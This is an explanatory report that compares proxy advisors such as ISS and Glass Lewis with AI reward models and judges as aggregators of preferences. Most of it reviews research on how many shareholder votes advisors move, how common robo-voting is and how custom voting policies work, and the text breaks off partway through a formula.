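# Proxy advisors, AI evaluators and the concentration of influence over collective preferences

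## What do proxy advisors, reward models and AI judges have in common?

A proxy advisor is a firm that sells institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, research and recommendations on how to vote their shares. A reward model is a model that learns from people's choices between AI outputs to give new outputs a numerical score. AI developers then train their systems to raise that score. Both are intermediary aggregators, meaning bodies or systems that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one signal on which others act. Scholars of finance and law have studied proxy advisors for well over a decade, while research on their AI counterparts is newer.

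### One ballot item, from fund to count

In 2024, shareholders of AtriCure, a US medical device maker, had to vote on a proposal to shield the company's officers from some lawsuits, a protection that Delaware law had recently begun to permit. The two leading proxy advisors disagreed about it, as Lux, Choe and Terry (2026) describe in *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*. Glass Lewis recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that officers should meet the highest standard of conduct, while Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) recommended voting for it.

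Suppose a mutual fund owns AtriCure shares and takes Glass Lewis's advice. The fund receives a proxy card. According to *Asset Management Fundamentals Proxy Voting* (2025), a guide from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, the card lists each proposal, the valid voting options and management's recommendation. Meanwhile, Glass Lewis's analysts apply the firm's voting policy to AtriCure's public documents and arrive at a recommendation of "against".

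*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026), which draws on Glass Lewis's own records, describes how the fund receives that recommendation. The firm's voting platform, Viewpoint, fills in the fund's ballot with the recommended votes. Someone at the fund can change them. If nobody does, and the fund has switched on automatic submission, the platform sends the ballot on a date the fund chose in advance, which for most funds is four days before the meeting. ISS and Broadridge run the other two main platforms. A proxy agent, which handles the mailing and counting of votes for the company, then adds the fund's shares to the tally. *Corporate Shareholder Meetings* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes this division of labour. A fund that followed ISS would have voted the other way on the same facts.

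The "against" was the advisor's benchmark recommendation, the standard one it gives every client that has no policy of its own. A client can instead write a custom policy, a set of voting rules that the advisor applies for the client. Lux and colleagues overstate their case when they complain that Glass Lewis channelled all of its roughly 1,300 clients through one house view of AtriCure. About 80% of the funds in Hu and colleagues' data had custom policies, some of which may well have produced a "for" recommendation.

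### Why funds buy advice

A fund could read AtriCure's documents itself, but it would have many other companies' documents to read too. The average institution in Hu and colleagues' data ran 44 funds, and the average fund held shares in 49 companies, which works out to roughly two thousand ballots a year. Most of the largest US companies hold their meetings between mid-March and early June. An advisor can read each company's papers once and sell the result to many clients. According to GAO, in 2016 ISS covered about 39,000 meetings in 115 countries and cast more than 8.5 million ballots a year for some 1,600 institutional clients.

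A fund also gains little from doing its own research. The average fund in the same data held $1.9 million of stock in a typical company. If the right result on an item would raise the company's value by 1%, the fund's vote earns it $19,000, but only if that vote decides the outcome. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, even research that is certain to find the right answer is worth about $19 to the fund, while every other shareholder benefits for free. Hu and colleagues include both the fund's small share of the gain and its small chance of deciding the outcome in their model of when a fund will pay for advice that fits its views.

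A fund manager who has taken on the job of voting cannot simply ignore the ballots. Lux and colleagues trace this obligation to a 1974 law that required pension plan managers to vote in the interest of beneficiaries, and to a 2003 rule from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC required investment advisers to adopt written policies for voting in their clients' best interests, and mutual funds to publish their votes every year on Form N-PX. GAO reports that some advisers concluded they could meet this duty, and show that no conflict of interest had influenced the vote, by following an outside firm's recommendations. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* repeats that an adviser who votes for clients should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete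 information, but also confirms that an adviser does not have to accept voting authority.

The Mercatus Center's *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful*, a policy brief that favours reform, attributes much of the industry to regulation. The dates only partly support this. Glass Lewis opened in 2003, the year of the SEC rule, but ISS had opened in 1985. GAO points to other causes as well. By 2016 institutions owned 70% of the shares in US public companies, and 91% of institutions voted, compared with 28% of individual investors. Congress had also added to the voting workload in 2010 by requiring regular shareholder votes on executive pay.

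### ISS and Glass Lewis

ISS, which belongs to the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, has more than 3,000 clients worldwide, according to Lux and colleagues. Glass Lewis serves more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds. In September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

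The Mercatus Center, among others, says that ISS and Glass Lewis hold 97% of the US market, but ISS says it has not verified that figure and cannot confirm it. The figure was hard to check because outsiders could rarely tell which advisor a fund used. Shu's *The proxy advisory industry* identifies the advisor from the formatting and wording of N-PX forms, which advisors file on behalf of clients. It estimates that ISS had 48% of assets under advice in 2021 and Glass Lewis had 42%. ISS's share had been stable over the preceding decade, while Glass Lewis's had grown.

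Together, the two firms have 90% of the market, close to the "more than 90 percent" that the Justice Department cited in August 2026. The 90% figure is the better one to use, although it comes only from mutual funds' filings and does not cover every kind of investor. It also measures who buys advice, not who follows it. BlackRock, the giant asset manager, buys from both firms. Concentration here means that a few intermediaries have a large share of the influence over an outcome. The two firms' market share makes such concentration plausible but does not prove it.

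### One AI answer, from comparison to training update

Lambert's lecture on training AI with human feedback, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, shows two AI models' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One rhymes tidily and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. There is no correct answer to check them against, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask someone which one is better. Preference data is made up of records of these choices, each showing which answer a person preferred for a given request.

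A developer collects many of these comparisons and fits a reward model to them. The reward model scores answers so that the one people chose from a pair tends to score higher. In the usual statistical model, equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that people would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. After that, no person has to look at each poem. The AI model in training writes a new poem, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the AI model's parameters to make high-scoring poems more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (2023) described the reward model as a critical filter between the underlying model and its users, and criticized outside researchers' lack of real access to it.

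Rubrics and AI judges can also supply the number. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an output, often with points attached. A rubric for the goldfish poem might give one point for brevity, two for a fish that is recognisably optimistic and one for an image the reader has not met before. An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade the outputs of AI models. It can apply the rubric to the poem and add up the points, or it can replace the human in picking the better of two poems. A reward model's standards lie in parameters that nobody can read directly. A rubric's standards are written down, though somebody still has to interpret them, and an AI judge's judgments depend on its own training as well as its instructions. The term "evaluator" covers reward models, rubrics and AI judges.

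Reward models and AI judges both reduce many considerations to one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model combines, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. The developer's wishes also affect the score, because companies give annotators detailed instructions on what to prefer. Companies rarely publish these instructions, though OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a 2022 model. Proxy advisors mix their inputs in a comparable way, surveying investors every year and then writing the policy themselves.

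### Agreement, influence, pivotal votes and homogenization

Agreement is the share of votes that match an intermediary's recommendations. It doesn't measure causal influence, which is the difference between the votes people cast and the votes they would have cast without the advice. A voter or group is pivotal when its votes exceed the winning margin, so that switching them would change the outcome. Homogenization means that decisions become more alike than they would be without the shared component.

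An invented example shows how much agreement with an advisor can differ from the advisor's influence. A hundred funds with one vote each face a ballot of 20 items. Nineteen are routine, such as approving the auditor, and the advisor and all the funds favour them. This proportion is realistic, since Lux and colleagues put low-dispute items at around 95% of the ballot. The twentieth is a contested proposal that the advisor supports. In the first of three cases, every fund decides without reading the advice, and 70 vote for the proposal. Votes match recommendations 1,970 times out of 2,000, but the advisor has no influence. In the other two cases, ten funds follow the advice against their own leanings.

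| Case | Contested item without advice | Contested item with advice | Agreement, all items | Votes moved | Result changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decide alone | 70–30 | 70–30 | 98.5% | 0 | No |
| Ten follow, wide margin | 60–40 | 70–30 | 98.5% | 10 | No |
| Ten follow, narrow margin | 44–56 | 54–46 | 97.7% | 10 | Yes |

The first two cases produce the same vote totals, so comparing votes with recommendations cannot distinguish them. Agreement is lowest in the third case, the only one where the advice decided the result. Homogenization is also separate from influence over the result. In the second case, the advice made the funds more alike without changing the result, while in the third it changed the result and left the funds, if anything, slightly more evenly divided. Narrow margins are common enough for the third case to matter. Lux and colleagues cite a 2019 BlackRock analysis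 in which nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in recent seasons were decided by a margin of 10% or less.

Inferring influence from agreement requires some idea of what the followers would have done alone. Shu compares an advisor's subscribers with other investors voting on the same proposal. The proposal's merits are the same for both groups, so a gap between their votes suggests that the advice had an effect, and Shu finds gaps for both firms. Some of the gap could still come from funds choosing the advisor whose views they already shared.

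The same distinctions apply to AI, though imperfectly. Agreement with an evaluator doesn't prove its influence. Two chatbots may both write answers that a certain reward model scores highly because they learned from much the same text, even if neither developer used that reward model. To find influence, a researcher would train the same starting model with different evaluators and compare the results. "Pivotal" has no exact counterpart, since nobody counts votes on an AI answer; the closest equivalent is whether replacing one evaluator would change what users see. Homogenization would mean that models from different developers become more alike because they shared an evaluator.

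### A likeness to be tested

Do shared AI evaluators concentrate and homogenize the preferences that shape deployed models, and what can we learn about this from proxy advisors? The similarity between the two cases is a hypothesis to be tested. Evaluators might have much more influence than proxy advisors, because a fund manager can open the ballot and change a vote, while a model in training has no such step. They might also have less, because a developer can mix several evaluators or drop one, perhaps more readily than a small fund drops its voting platform. There is also less evidence about evaluators. Mutual funds have to publish their votes, which let Shu link them to their advisors, but the path from a lab's preference data to its model's behaviour remains, in Lambert's words, "largely unaudited". The 90% share held by two advisory firms also doesn't show how many evaluators shape the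 AI models in use.

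## How many shareholder votes do proxy advisors move?

Support for a proposal is usually much lower when ISS opposes it than when ISS approves. Larcker, Tayan and Copland (2018), in *The Big Thumb on the Scale*, measured this gap in the 2017 voting records of 713 institutional investors. On "say on pay", the non-binding vote on what a company pays its top executives, institutional support was 95.3% when ISS recommended voting for and 67.6% when it recommended voting against, a gap of almost 28 points. The gap was 17 points for plans to pay employees in shares and 18 points for directors standing unopposed. In proxy contests, where an outside investor puts up rival candidates for the board, it was 73 points. Glass Lewis's gaps were smaller, at 16 points on pay, 12 on share plans and 64 in contests.

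These gaps do not show how many votes ISS moved. Malenko and Shen (2018) pointed out in a letter to the SEC that when ISS opposes a proposal and shareholders reject it, the proposal may simply have been bad. Investors' own accounts suggest that the advisors have modest influence. In a 2016 survey that Larcker and colleagues cite, only 7% of institutions named proxy advisors as the most influential contributors to their voting policies, but institutions have an obvious reason to present themselves as independent.

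*The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) gives four reasons why a fund's vote can match an advisor's recommendation. The fund and the advisor may react separately to the same facts. The fund may learn the facts from the advisor's report and then make up its own mind. It may have hired that advisor because it already agreed with the advisor's policies. Or it may have no view and vote as the advisor recommends. Choi and colleagues call only the last true causation, which is too strict if the question is how votes would differ without the advice. If a fund learns from ISS that a director skipped a third of the board's meetings, and votes against the director for that reason, ISS has changed the fund's vote unless the fund would have found out anyway.

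### Directors standing unopposed

Choi and colleagues studied about 16,000 board candidates at companies in the S&P 1500 share index in 2005 and 2006. All stood unopposed, so shareholders could only vote for them or withhold their votes. ISS recommended withholding votes from 6.8% of the candidates it covered, and these candidates received 20.3 percentage points less support than the rest.

Choi and colleagues then controlled for some two dozen facts that might have reduced a candidate's support regardless of ISS's recommendation, including poor attendance, seats on several other boards, an SEC investigation of the company, and a board's refusal to carry out a shareholder proposal that had won a majority. With these held constant, a negative recommendation was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the vote for a candidate with typical support. The researchers treat this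 as an upper limit, because ISS's analysts and the shareholders can both see problems that aren't in the data. But it is an upper limit only on the effect of the recommendation itself. If funds learned about a director's poor attendance from ISS, the calculation attributes their votes to the attendance record, not to ISS.

Their second test uses individual shareholders, who rarely see ISS's advice, as a comparison group. On average, institutions held 60% of a company's shares and individuals held 35%. By comparing companies with different mixes of owners, the researchers estimated that when ISS recommended against a candidate, support was 17.7 points lower among institutions and 7.0 points lower among individuals. If individuals did not know about the recommendation, their 7-point drop must reflect the candidate's faults. Institutions presumably reacted to the same faults to the same degree,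 which leaves 10.7 points attributable to ISS's recommendation. Since institutions held 60% of the shares, that comes to 6.4% of all votes.

This subtraction works only if, without ISS, institutions would have voted like individuals. Choi and colleagues think this assumption probably makes their figure too high. At the time, brokers could vote shares whose owners had sent no instructions. By one estimate these made up 19% of all votes, and brokers generally cast them for management. The data include them among individuals' votes, so individuals look less critical of management than they were. The often-quoted conclusion that ISS shifts 6% to 10% of votes is Choi and colleagues' overall judgment, and neither test produces that range by itself.

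### The pay cutoff of 2010 and 2011

Estimates for pay votes used to be even further apart. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013, summarized by Larcker and colleagues) found that support at S&P 1500 companies in 2011 was 24.7 percentage points lower when ISS opposed the pay proposal. They calculated that ISS's own influence might be as little as 5.7 points, assuming, among other things, that every institution with a large stake in a company ignores ISS.

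Malenko and Shen's *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* uses a natural experiment that could narrow this range. In 2010 and 2011, ISS screened companies by total shareholder return, which is the change in share price plus dividends. If a company's return was below its industry's median over both one year and three years, ISS examined its pay practices in depth. Other companies usually got a positive recommendation without that examination. The paper uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff on the assumption that luck decides which side a borderline company lands on.

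A company slightly below the cutoff should therefore be much like one slightly above it, except that ISS looked harder at its pay. The chance of a negative recommendation was about 10% just above the cutoff and 25% just below it. Average support was about 3.7 percentage points lower just below the cutoff.

Most companies would have received the same recommendation on either side, so the 3.7 points have to come from the few that would not. Imagine 100 companies on each side. Ten on the upper side and 25 on the lower side get a negative recommendation, a difference of 15. If the cutoff makes no difference to the other 85, those 15 companies account for the whole loss of 370 points (100 × 3.7), which is about 25 points each. The same calculation in one line is:

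3.7 points ÷ 0.15 ≈ 25 points

The method fails if something else also changes at the cutoff, but Malenko and Shen have good evidence that nothing did. ISS dropped the rule in 2012, and pay votes that year show no jump at the old cutoff. The same shareholders also voted on directors at these companies in 2010 and 2011. ISS did not apply the rule to those elections, and they show no jump either. Company size, pay levels and Glass Lewis's recommendations were similar on both sides of the cutoff. A company could not easily have controlled which side it landed on, because the cutoff depended on the share prices of its whole industry.

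The 25-point estimate is imprecise. It rests on 403 pay votes at companies within five percentage points of the cutoff, and its standard error is about 11 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 47 points. Even that interval may be unreliable, because the cutoff predicts ISS's recommendations rather weakly in so small a group. (The F-statistic, the usual measure of this, is about 4.5, and researchers generally look for at least 10.) Widening the window to nine percentage points raises the sample to 717 votes and makes the cutoff a strong enough predictor. The estimate is then 23 points, with an interval of about 11 to 36. An effect as small as 5.7 points is hard to reconcile with that result, but 15 or 30 points would be consistent with it.

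The result applies to say-on-pay votes at companies whose returns were close to their industry's median and whose recommendation depended on whether ISS took a closer look. It does not cover companies with pay so extreme that ISS would have objected regardless. Nearly all of the data come from 2011, the year these votes became mandatory for most large companies. Malenko and Shen suggest that the result may hold more widely, because the raw gap in shareholder support between proposals ISS supported and those it opposed was also about 25 points in their sample, and stayed between 25 and 29 points through 2014. If the raw gap was a fair measure of influence in 2011, it may have remained one. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because the estimate's interval runs from 3 to 47 points and the true effect could have been well below the raw gap.

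Malenko and Shen also write that ISS "moves about a quarter of the votes" in their sample. That figure is the effect of ISS opposing a pay package instead of supporting it, and ISS opposed only 12.7% of them. Averaged over every pay vote, the 25-point effect comes to about 3% of votes.

### Clients, institutions and individuals

Shu compares how each advisor's clients and other investors voted, using mutual fund votes from 2007 to 2021. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than non-clients to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Shu finds a similar pattern for say on pay and for shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues.

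These are percentages of the clients' votes, not of all votes. ISS has 48% of the market, so a 20-point shift among its clients would move roughly 10% of all advised funds' votes. This rough conversion assumes that big funds respond as much as small ones, but it puts Shu's result near the top of Choi and colleagues' range. Funds prefer like-minded advisors, which inflates the gap between how ISS's clients and non-clients vote. But many non-clients use Glass Lewis, which sometimes opposes the same directors, and this shrinks the gap.

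The largest gap is between institutions and individuals. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022), in *Retail shareholder participation in the proxy process*, used nearly comprehensive US ownership and voting records that showed how individuals voted, which Choi and colleagues had to infer from ownership. Lux and colleagues report the study's finding that when ISS opposed management, support was 50.7 points lower among institutions and 1.8 points lower among individuals. Lux and colleagues treat individuals as a natural control group, arguing that if ISS were merely good at spotting bad proposals, individuals would turn against the same proposals.

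Individuals and institutions may want different things, so that conclusion does not follow. Someone who has owned a company's shares for twenty years may see no harm in a chairman who is also the chief executive, while a pension fund may object on principle, whether or not ISS mentions it. ISS also surveys institutions when it writes its policies, so it will tend to raise objections that institutions share. Most individual shareholders do not vote, which makes those who do an unusual group. Brav and colleagues find that these voters punish the management of poorly performing firms, so they do pay attention to how a company is doing. The 1.8 points may just mean that they and ISS rarely object to the same things.

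Another reason for caution is that 50.7 points is too large to be ISS's effect on pay votes, where the whole raw gap among institutions is about 28 points. More divisive items, such as proxy contests, presumably account for much of the figure. The comparison is strong evidence that individuals do not follow ISS, but much weaker evidence of how institutions would vote without it.

The estimates cover different items and different voters, which makes them easy to misquote:

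| Estimate | Items | Whose votes | Change when ISS opposes management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Unopposed directors, 2005–06 | All shareholders | 6–10 points |
| Malenko and Shen | Say on pay, 2010–11 | All shareholders | 25 points (interval about 3–47) |
| Shu | Directors, 2007–21 | ISS's clients, compared with other investors | 20 points |
| Brav and colleagues | Proposals generally | Institutions; individuals | 50.7 points; 1.8 points |

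The difference between the first two rows probably reflects method as much as topic. Shareholders may rely on ISS more for pay, which is technical, than for directors, but Malenko and Shen mention a 2015 working paper by Bach and Metzger that uses a different natural experiment and estimates a 25-point effect for directors too. Malenko and Shen's design deals best with the problem of shared judgment, so the effect on pay votes is more likely than not to be well above 10 points. The size of the effect on director votes is less certain.

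Little of this evidence is recent. A May 2026 review by Lux and colleagues still relies on studies from 2022 or earlier. One reason may be that ISS's recommendations have disappeared from the databases that researchers used. Outsiders can therefore no longer easily check the older results against new votes. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick were able to use Glass Lewis's own records for their 2026 paper, so Larcker and Tayan (2024) go too far when they say, in *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors*, that the loss of the ISS data makes future studies impossible.

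### The largest managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the Big Three) cast about 25% of the votes at the annual meetings of S&P 500 companies, and they often vote against ISS's advice. In the 2016 and 2017 seasons, ISS backed more than 70% of shareholder proposals, while four of the largest asset managers supported between 14% and 33% of them. These numbers come from an article by BlackRock's co-founder Barbara Novick, which argues that BlackRock makes its own choices, and Lux and colleagues repeat them.

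Academic research points the same way, though less strongly. In a 2022 study described by Lux and colleagues, Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg examined items on which ISS and management disagreed. Index funds, which hold all the companies in a share index, sided with management 55.5% of the time, and the Big Three did so more often. Index funds therefore don't always follow ISS, but ISS may still influence them. They voted against management in a large share of these disputes, and they might have backed management even more often if ISS had made no recommendation.

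Lux and colleagues argue that smaller institutions that vote with ISS must be deferring to it, because if ISS's advice were obviously right, the managers with the best research would agree with it too. However, the Big Three may differ from small funds in their goals as well as their knowledge. Malenko and Shen offer better support for the conclusion. They split their sample by ownership and found that ISS's effect was 41 points at companies with many small institutional owners, and 21 points where a few institutions held large stakes. Each half contains fewer than 400 votes and the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

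### From votes to results

Most shareholder votes are too lopsided for any of these effects to change the result. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, calculated the margin of victory in 489,657 corporate elections between 2003 and 2018. The margin was under 5% in only 2.7% of them. The typical margin was 67%, or about 83.5% of votes on one side and 16.5% on the other. Since each vote that switches sides narrows the margin by two votes, reversing a typical result would take a shift of more than 33% of the votes, which is more than Choi and colleagues or Malenko and Shen attribute to ISS.

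In the pay votes of 2010 and 2011, ISS opposed 256 of the 2,020 packages in Malenko and Shen's full sample, and only 29 of those 256 failed. Every package that ISS supported passed. ISS's opposition can therefore have defeated at most 29 packages, or 1.4% of the total. ISS could not have defeated many more by opposing every package, because nine in ten of those it supported won at least 83% of the vote and would have survived a 25-point loss.

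Votes on shareholder proposals are often much closer. In the 2019 BlackRock analysis, nearly a quarter were within a margin of 10%. This is consistent with the 2.7% figure, which uses a stricter threshold and covers all corporate elections, most of them routine. A 10-point margin is reversed if just over 5% of votes switch sides, so even the low end of Choi and colleagues' range would be enough, assuming their result for directors also holds for shareholder proposals. Yet ISS's support is far from a guarantee. ISS backed most shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, but they rarely win a majority, as Copland, Larcker and Tayan (2018) point out in *Proxy Advisory Firms*.

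When a result is that close, ISS's followers are seldom the only group that could have reversed it. An earlier version of Brav and colleagues' *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, which used individuals' voting records from 2015 to 2017, found that individual shareholders affected as many outcomes as the Big Three, even though they voted less often and less uniformly. When several groups are pivotal on the same item, it is arbitrary to say that one of them decided it.

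A company may also make changes after a vote it wins. Copland and colleagues cite research in which an unopposed director typically received 94% support, and companies were highly likely to respond when support fell to 80% or less. On pay, Ertimur and colleagues found that more than 70% of US companies facing at least 30% opposition changed their policies afterwards. The disagreement between the estimates of ISS's influence therefore matters a great deal. A pay package might win 93% of the vote with ISS's support. If ISS's opposition lowers that by 6 to 10 points, the package still gets at least 83%, and few boards would worry. If it lowers support by 25 points, the package gets 68%, a level at which most companies make changes.

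Some companies adjust their proposals to suit ISS before anyone votes. Larcker and colleagues summarize a study by Gow, Larcker, McCall and Tayan of 4,230 plans for paying employees in shares, from 2004 to 2010. ISS limited the size of the plans it would support, and companies had to pay ISS to learn the limits. About a third of the plans came within 1% of the limit, and 96% of those were just under it. ISS could then recommend the plans and shareholders could approve them, so this influence would not appear in any estimate of the votes that ISS moves.

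## How often do institutions follow the advice mechanically?

A fund whose votes match ISS's recommendations may have studied each proposal and agreed, or it may have followed the recommendations without reviewing the proposals. Robo-voting usually means voting in line with an advisor's recommendations on almost every item. Estimates of how common it is seem to conflict. *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, counts 114 robo-voting institutions in 2020, with more than $5 trillion in assets. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2023) found that a third of US mutual fund families robo-voted in 2021, but that robo-voters had voted only about 2% of shares in recent years.

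### What happens to a ballot that nobody opens

Before any meeting, a fund chooses whether its voting platform will follow the advisor's benchmark policy or a custom one. It also chooses whether the platform may submit ballots automatically, and when. As in the AtriCure example, the platform then fills in each ballot, which the SEC calls pre-population, and submits it on the chosen date unless the fund's staff intervene.

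Most funds on Glass Lewis's platform submit their votes automatically four days before the meeting (six for a Monday meeting). Hu and colleagues report that most of the others either submit as soon as the recommendation arrives or leave automatic submission off. If a company objects to the advice, it can file a reply with the SEC, but some funds will already have voted.

Automatic submission is common. In Hu and colleagues' data for 2011 to 2017, funds submitted only 36% of their ballots by hand, and the platform sent the rest. Each ballot counts equally in that percentage, whatever the size of the account. Many of the automatically submitted ballots contained votes that followed the client's own policy, so not all of them were robo-votes in the usual sense.

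### Why the counts differ

The number of asset managers counted as following ISS mechanically depends heavily on the threshold used. In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), the American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), a think tank with corporate funding, lists 175 managers that voted with ISS more than 95% of the time. Together they had over $5 trillion in assets. According to the Manhattan Institute, ACCF's count fell to 82 managers with $1.3 trillion at a 99% threshold.

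A manager can get close to 95% without following anyone. Vanguard voted with ISS 94% of the time on almost 800,000 proposals, although it has detailed policies of its own. If about 95% of items are routine, as Lux and colleagues estimate, a fund that agrees with ISS on all of those reaches 95% even if it opposes ISS on every contested item. To reach 99%, it must also agree on at least 80% of the contested items, because disagreeing on a fifth of the remaining 5% uses up the 1% allowance. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

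| Agreement threshold | Agreement needed on contested items | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 175 asset managers with over $5 trillion (ACCF) |
| 99% | 80% | 82 asset managers with $1.3 trillion (ACCF); 33% of mutual fund families in 2021 (Matsusaka and Shu) |
| 99.5% | 90% | 114 institutions with $5.01 trillion in 2020 (Manhattan Institute) |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20% of mutual fund families in 2021 (Matsusaka and Shu) |

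The Manhattan Institute used a stricter threshold than ACCF's 99% but arrived at a larger total, probably in part because it covered more investors. It included followers of Glass Lewis, who made up 14% of the 114, and public pension funds such as the Teacher Retirement System of Texas, which matched ISS 100% of the time.

The Manhattan Institute's threshold is also looser than it looks, because it applies only to recommendations to vote "for". Suppose ISS supports 900 of 1,000 items and opposes the other 100. An investor that approved all 1,000 would match every "for" recommendation and count as an ISS robo-voter, even though it voted against ISS's advice on the other 100.

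Investors also move in and out of the count easily. The number of robo-voting institutions fell from 121 in 2019 to 114 in 2020, but 33 of the 114 were new, so about 40 must have dropped out. Some of this turnover reflects only small changes in voting. RMB Capital became a robo-voter when its agreement with ISS rose from 99.4% to 99.9%. Other investors did start deferring to ISS. Segall Bryant & Hamill, a Chicago asset manager, rewrote its policy to follow ISS's guidelines on most issues, and its agreement rose from 97.2% to 99.7%.

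The Manhattan Institute defines robo-voting as following a proxy advisor's advice "without any independent review", and wants investment managers to disclose how often they vote as their advisors recommend. Voting records cannot show whether anyone reviewed the advice. Ervine (2025), in *Robo-Voting*, a post for corporate lawyers, also says it is hard to tell an investor that votes automatically from one that keeps reaching the advisor's conclusion independently.

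Matsusaka and Shu have the same problem, but their data are better. They studied more than 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021, using Shu's method of identifying advisors from N-PX forms to compare each fund with the advisor it actually used. In 2021, 33% of fund families robo-voted: 22% with ISS, 4% with Glass Lewis and 6% with company management (the parts don't sum to 33% because of rounding). So only about a quarter of fund families robo-voted with a proxy advisor. The overall robo-voting rate rose between 2009 and 2013 and then stayed roughly stable.

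### Many small robo-voters

The 33% figure counts each fund family once, so a firm with one small fund weighs as much as Vanguard. Robo-voting families tend to be small. In 2021, robo-voters following ISS cast 1.1% of votes, those following Glass Lewis cast 0.2% and those following management cast 0.1%. Shu also finds that robo-voting is especially common among investors that offer index funds, which keep costs low and have little reason to pay for research. The $5 trillion in the Manhattan Institute's report covers everything the institutions managed, which can include bonds and foreign shares as well as shares in US companies, so it is not comparable with these percentages.

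Matsusaka and Shu found that robo-voters' combined votes exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections. If the margin means the gap between the two sides, this slightly understates how often robo-voters could change a result, because those with 2% of the votes could reverse a gap of almost 4% by switching sides, if they had all voted with the winning side. But Câmara and colleagues found margins under 5% in only 2.7% of elections, so correcting for this cannot add much.

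The omission of pension funds could matter more, since Matsusaka and Shu suspect that these funds robo-vote a great deal. Researchers have concentrated on mutual funds because these have had to report their votes, as *Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026) explains, and data on other institutions have only recently become available. If pension funds raised the robo-voted share to 5%, a block of that size, voting together, could reverse any margin under 10%. Nearly a quarter of the shareholder proposals in BlackRock's 2019 analysis were about that close. The 5% is only an illustration, but the "under 2% of elections" finding covers mutual funds and mostly routine items, so it is little guide to how often all robo-voters together could decide a close shareholder proposal.

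Matsusaka and Shu also miss funds that watch a few issues closely and delegate everything else. Such a fund can fall below 99% agreement because of the issues it watches, even though nobody there looks at most of its votes.

### The effect of the voting platform

Some investors buy advice from both ISS and Glass Lewis but vote on only one firm's platform. Shu finds that those who use ISS's platform vote with ISS 13 percentage points more often, while those who use Glass Lewis's platform vote with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Since they all receive both firms' advice, differences in access are unlikely to explain the gaps. Pre-filled ballots could explain them, because changing a vote takes more effort than leaving it alone.

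Another explanation is that investors choose a platform that suits their views. An investor that usually prefers Glass Lewis's recommendations has a reason to use a platform that already fills them in. Shu did not assign platforms at random, so the platforms' own effect is probably smaller than the gaps. Still, the gaps are large for investors who have a second opinion available.

### Custom policies

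Advisors can pre-fill a ballot according to the client's voting policy instead of their own. At an SEC roundtable in 2018, the chief executive of ISS said that clients used their own custom policies to vote 87% of the shares ISS handled. His counterpart at Glass Lewis estimated that at least 80% of voting followed some kind of customized approach. Both firms had an interest in reporting high figures, because critics accuse them of controlling corporate elections.

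Hu and colleagues provide stronger evidence, although they too depend on Glass Lewis, which supplied the data and answered their questions about it. They studied 333 institutions and 25,046 funds that used its platform. About 80% of the funds had custom policies, but only 55% of the institutions did, because the institutions that customize tend to run more funds. Clients with custom policies held about 76% of the shares voted, a little below the figure Glass Lewis's chief executive had given. According to IPE, a pensions news outlet, Glass Lewis will stop providing standard benchmark guidelines in 2027.

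A custom policy may differ only slightly from the proxy advisor's benchmark. Glass Lewis sorts its customizing clients into three levels. Low-level clients make a few tweaks to the benchmark, medium-level clients depart from it on many kinds of proposal and set conditions for particular votes, and high-level clients have an entirely tailored policy. Of institutions, 28.5% were at the low level and 21.6% at the medium level, which leaves about 5% at the high level. Larger clients customized more heavily. Measured by the value of shares voted, half of Glass Lewis's clientele was at the medium level and 27% at the high level.

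Hu and colleagues could not see the custom policies, so they looked at automatically submitted ballots, which should contain exactly what the policy recommended. Among funds without a custom policy, 95.4% of these ballots matched Glass Lewis's benchmark on every item. (The figure should be 100%, but the researchers misclassified some manual votes as automatic.) Among funds with a custom policy, 74.5% matched, and only 58.6% did when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal. The researchers conclude that custom advice differs from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots.

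That does not mean it differs on 20% of votes, because a ballot counts as different if even one item on it departs from the benchmark. Suppose a fund votes 100 ballots with ten items each and departs from the benchmark on one item on each of 25 ballots. It still agrees with the benchmark on 975 of 1,000 votes, or 97.5%. It would count as a follower at a 95% threshold, although it followed its own policy wherever that policy differed from the benchmark. A fund with only a few custom rules might depart on one item on just ten of the ballots, which would put its agreement at 99%. The robo-voting counts and the customization figures can therefore both be right, and some funds may be counted in both.

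### How custom policies change research

Hu and colleagues explain customization with a model of voting in two stages. In the model, the value a fund places on approving a proposal is proportional to

X + βY

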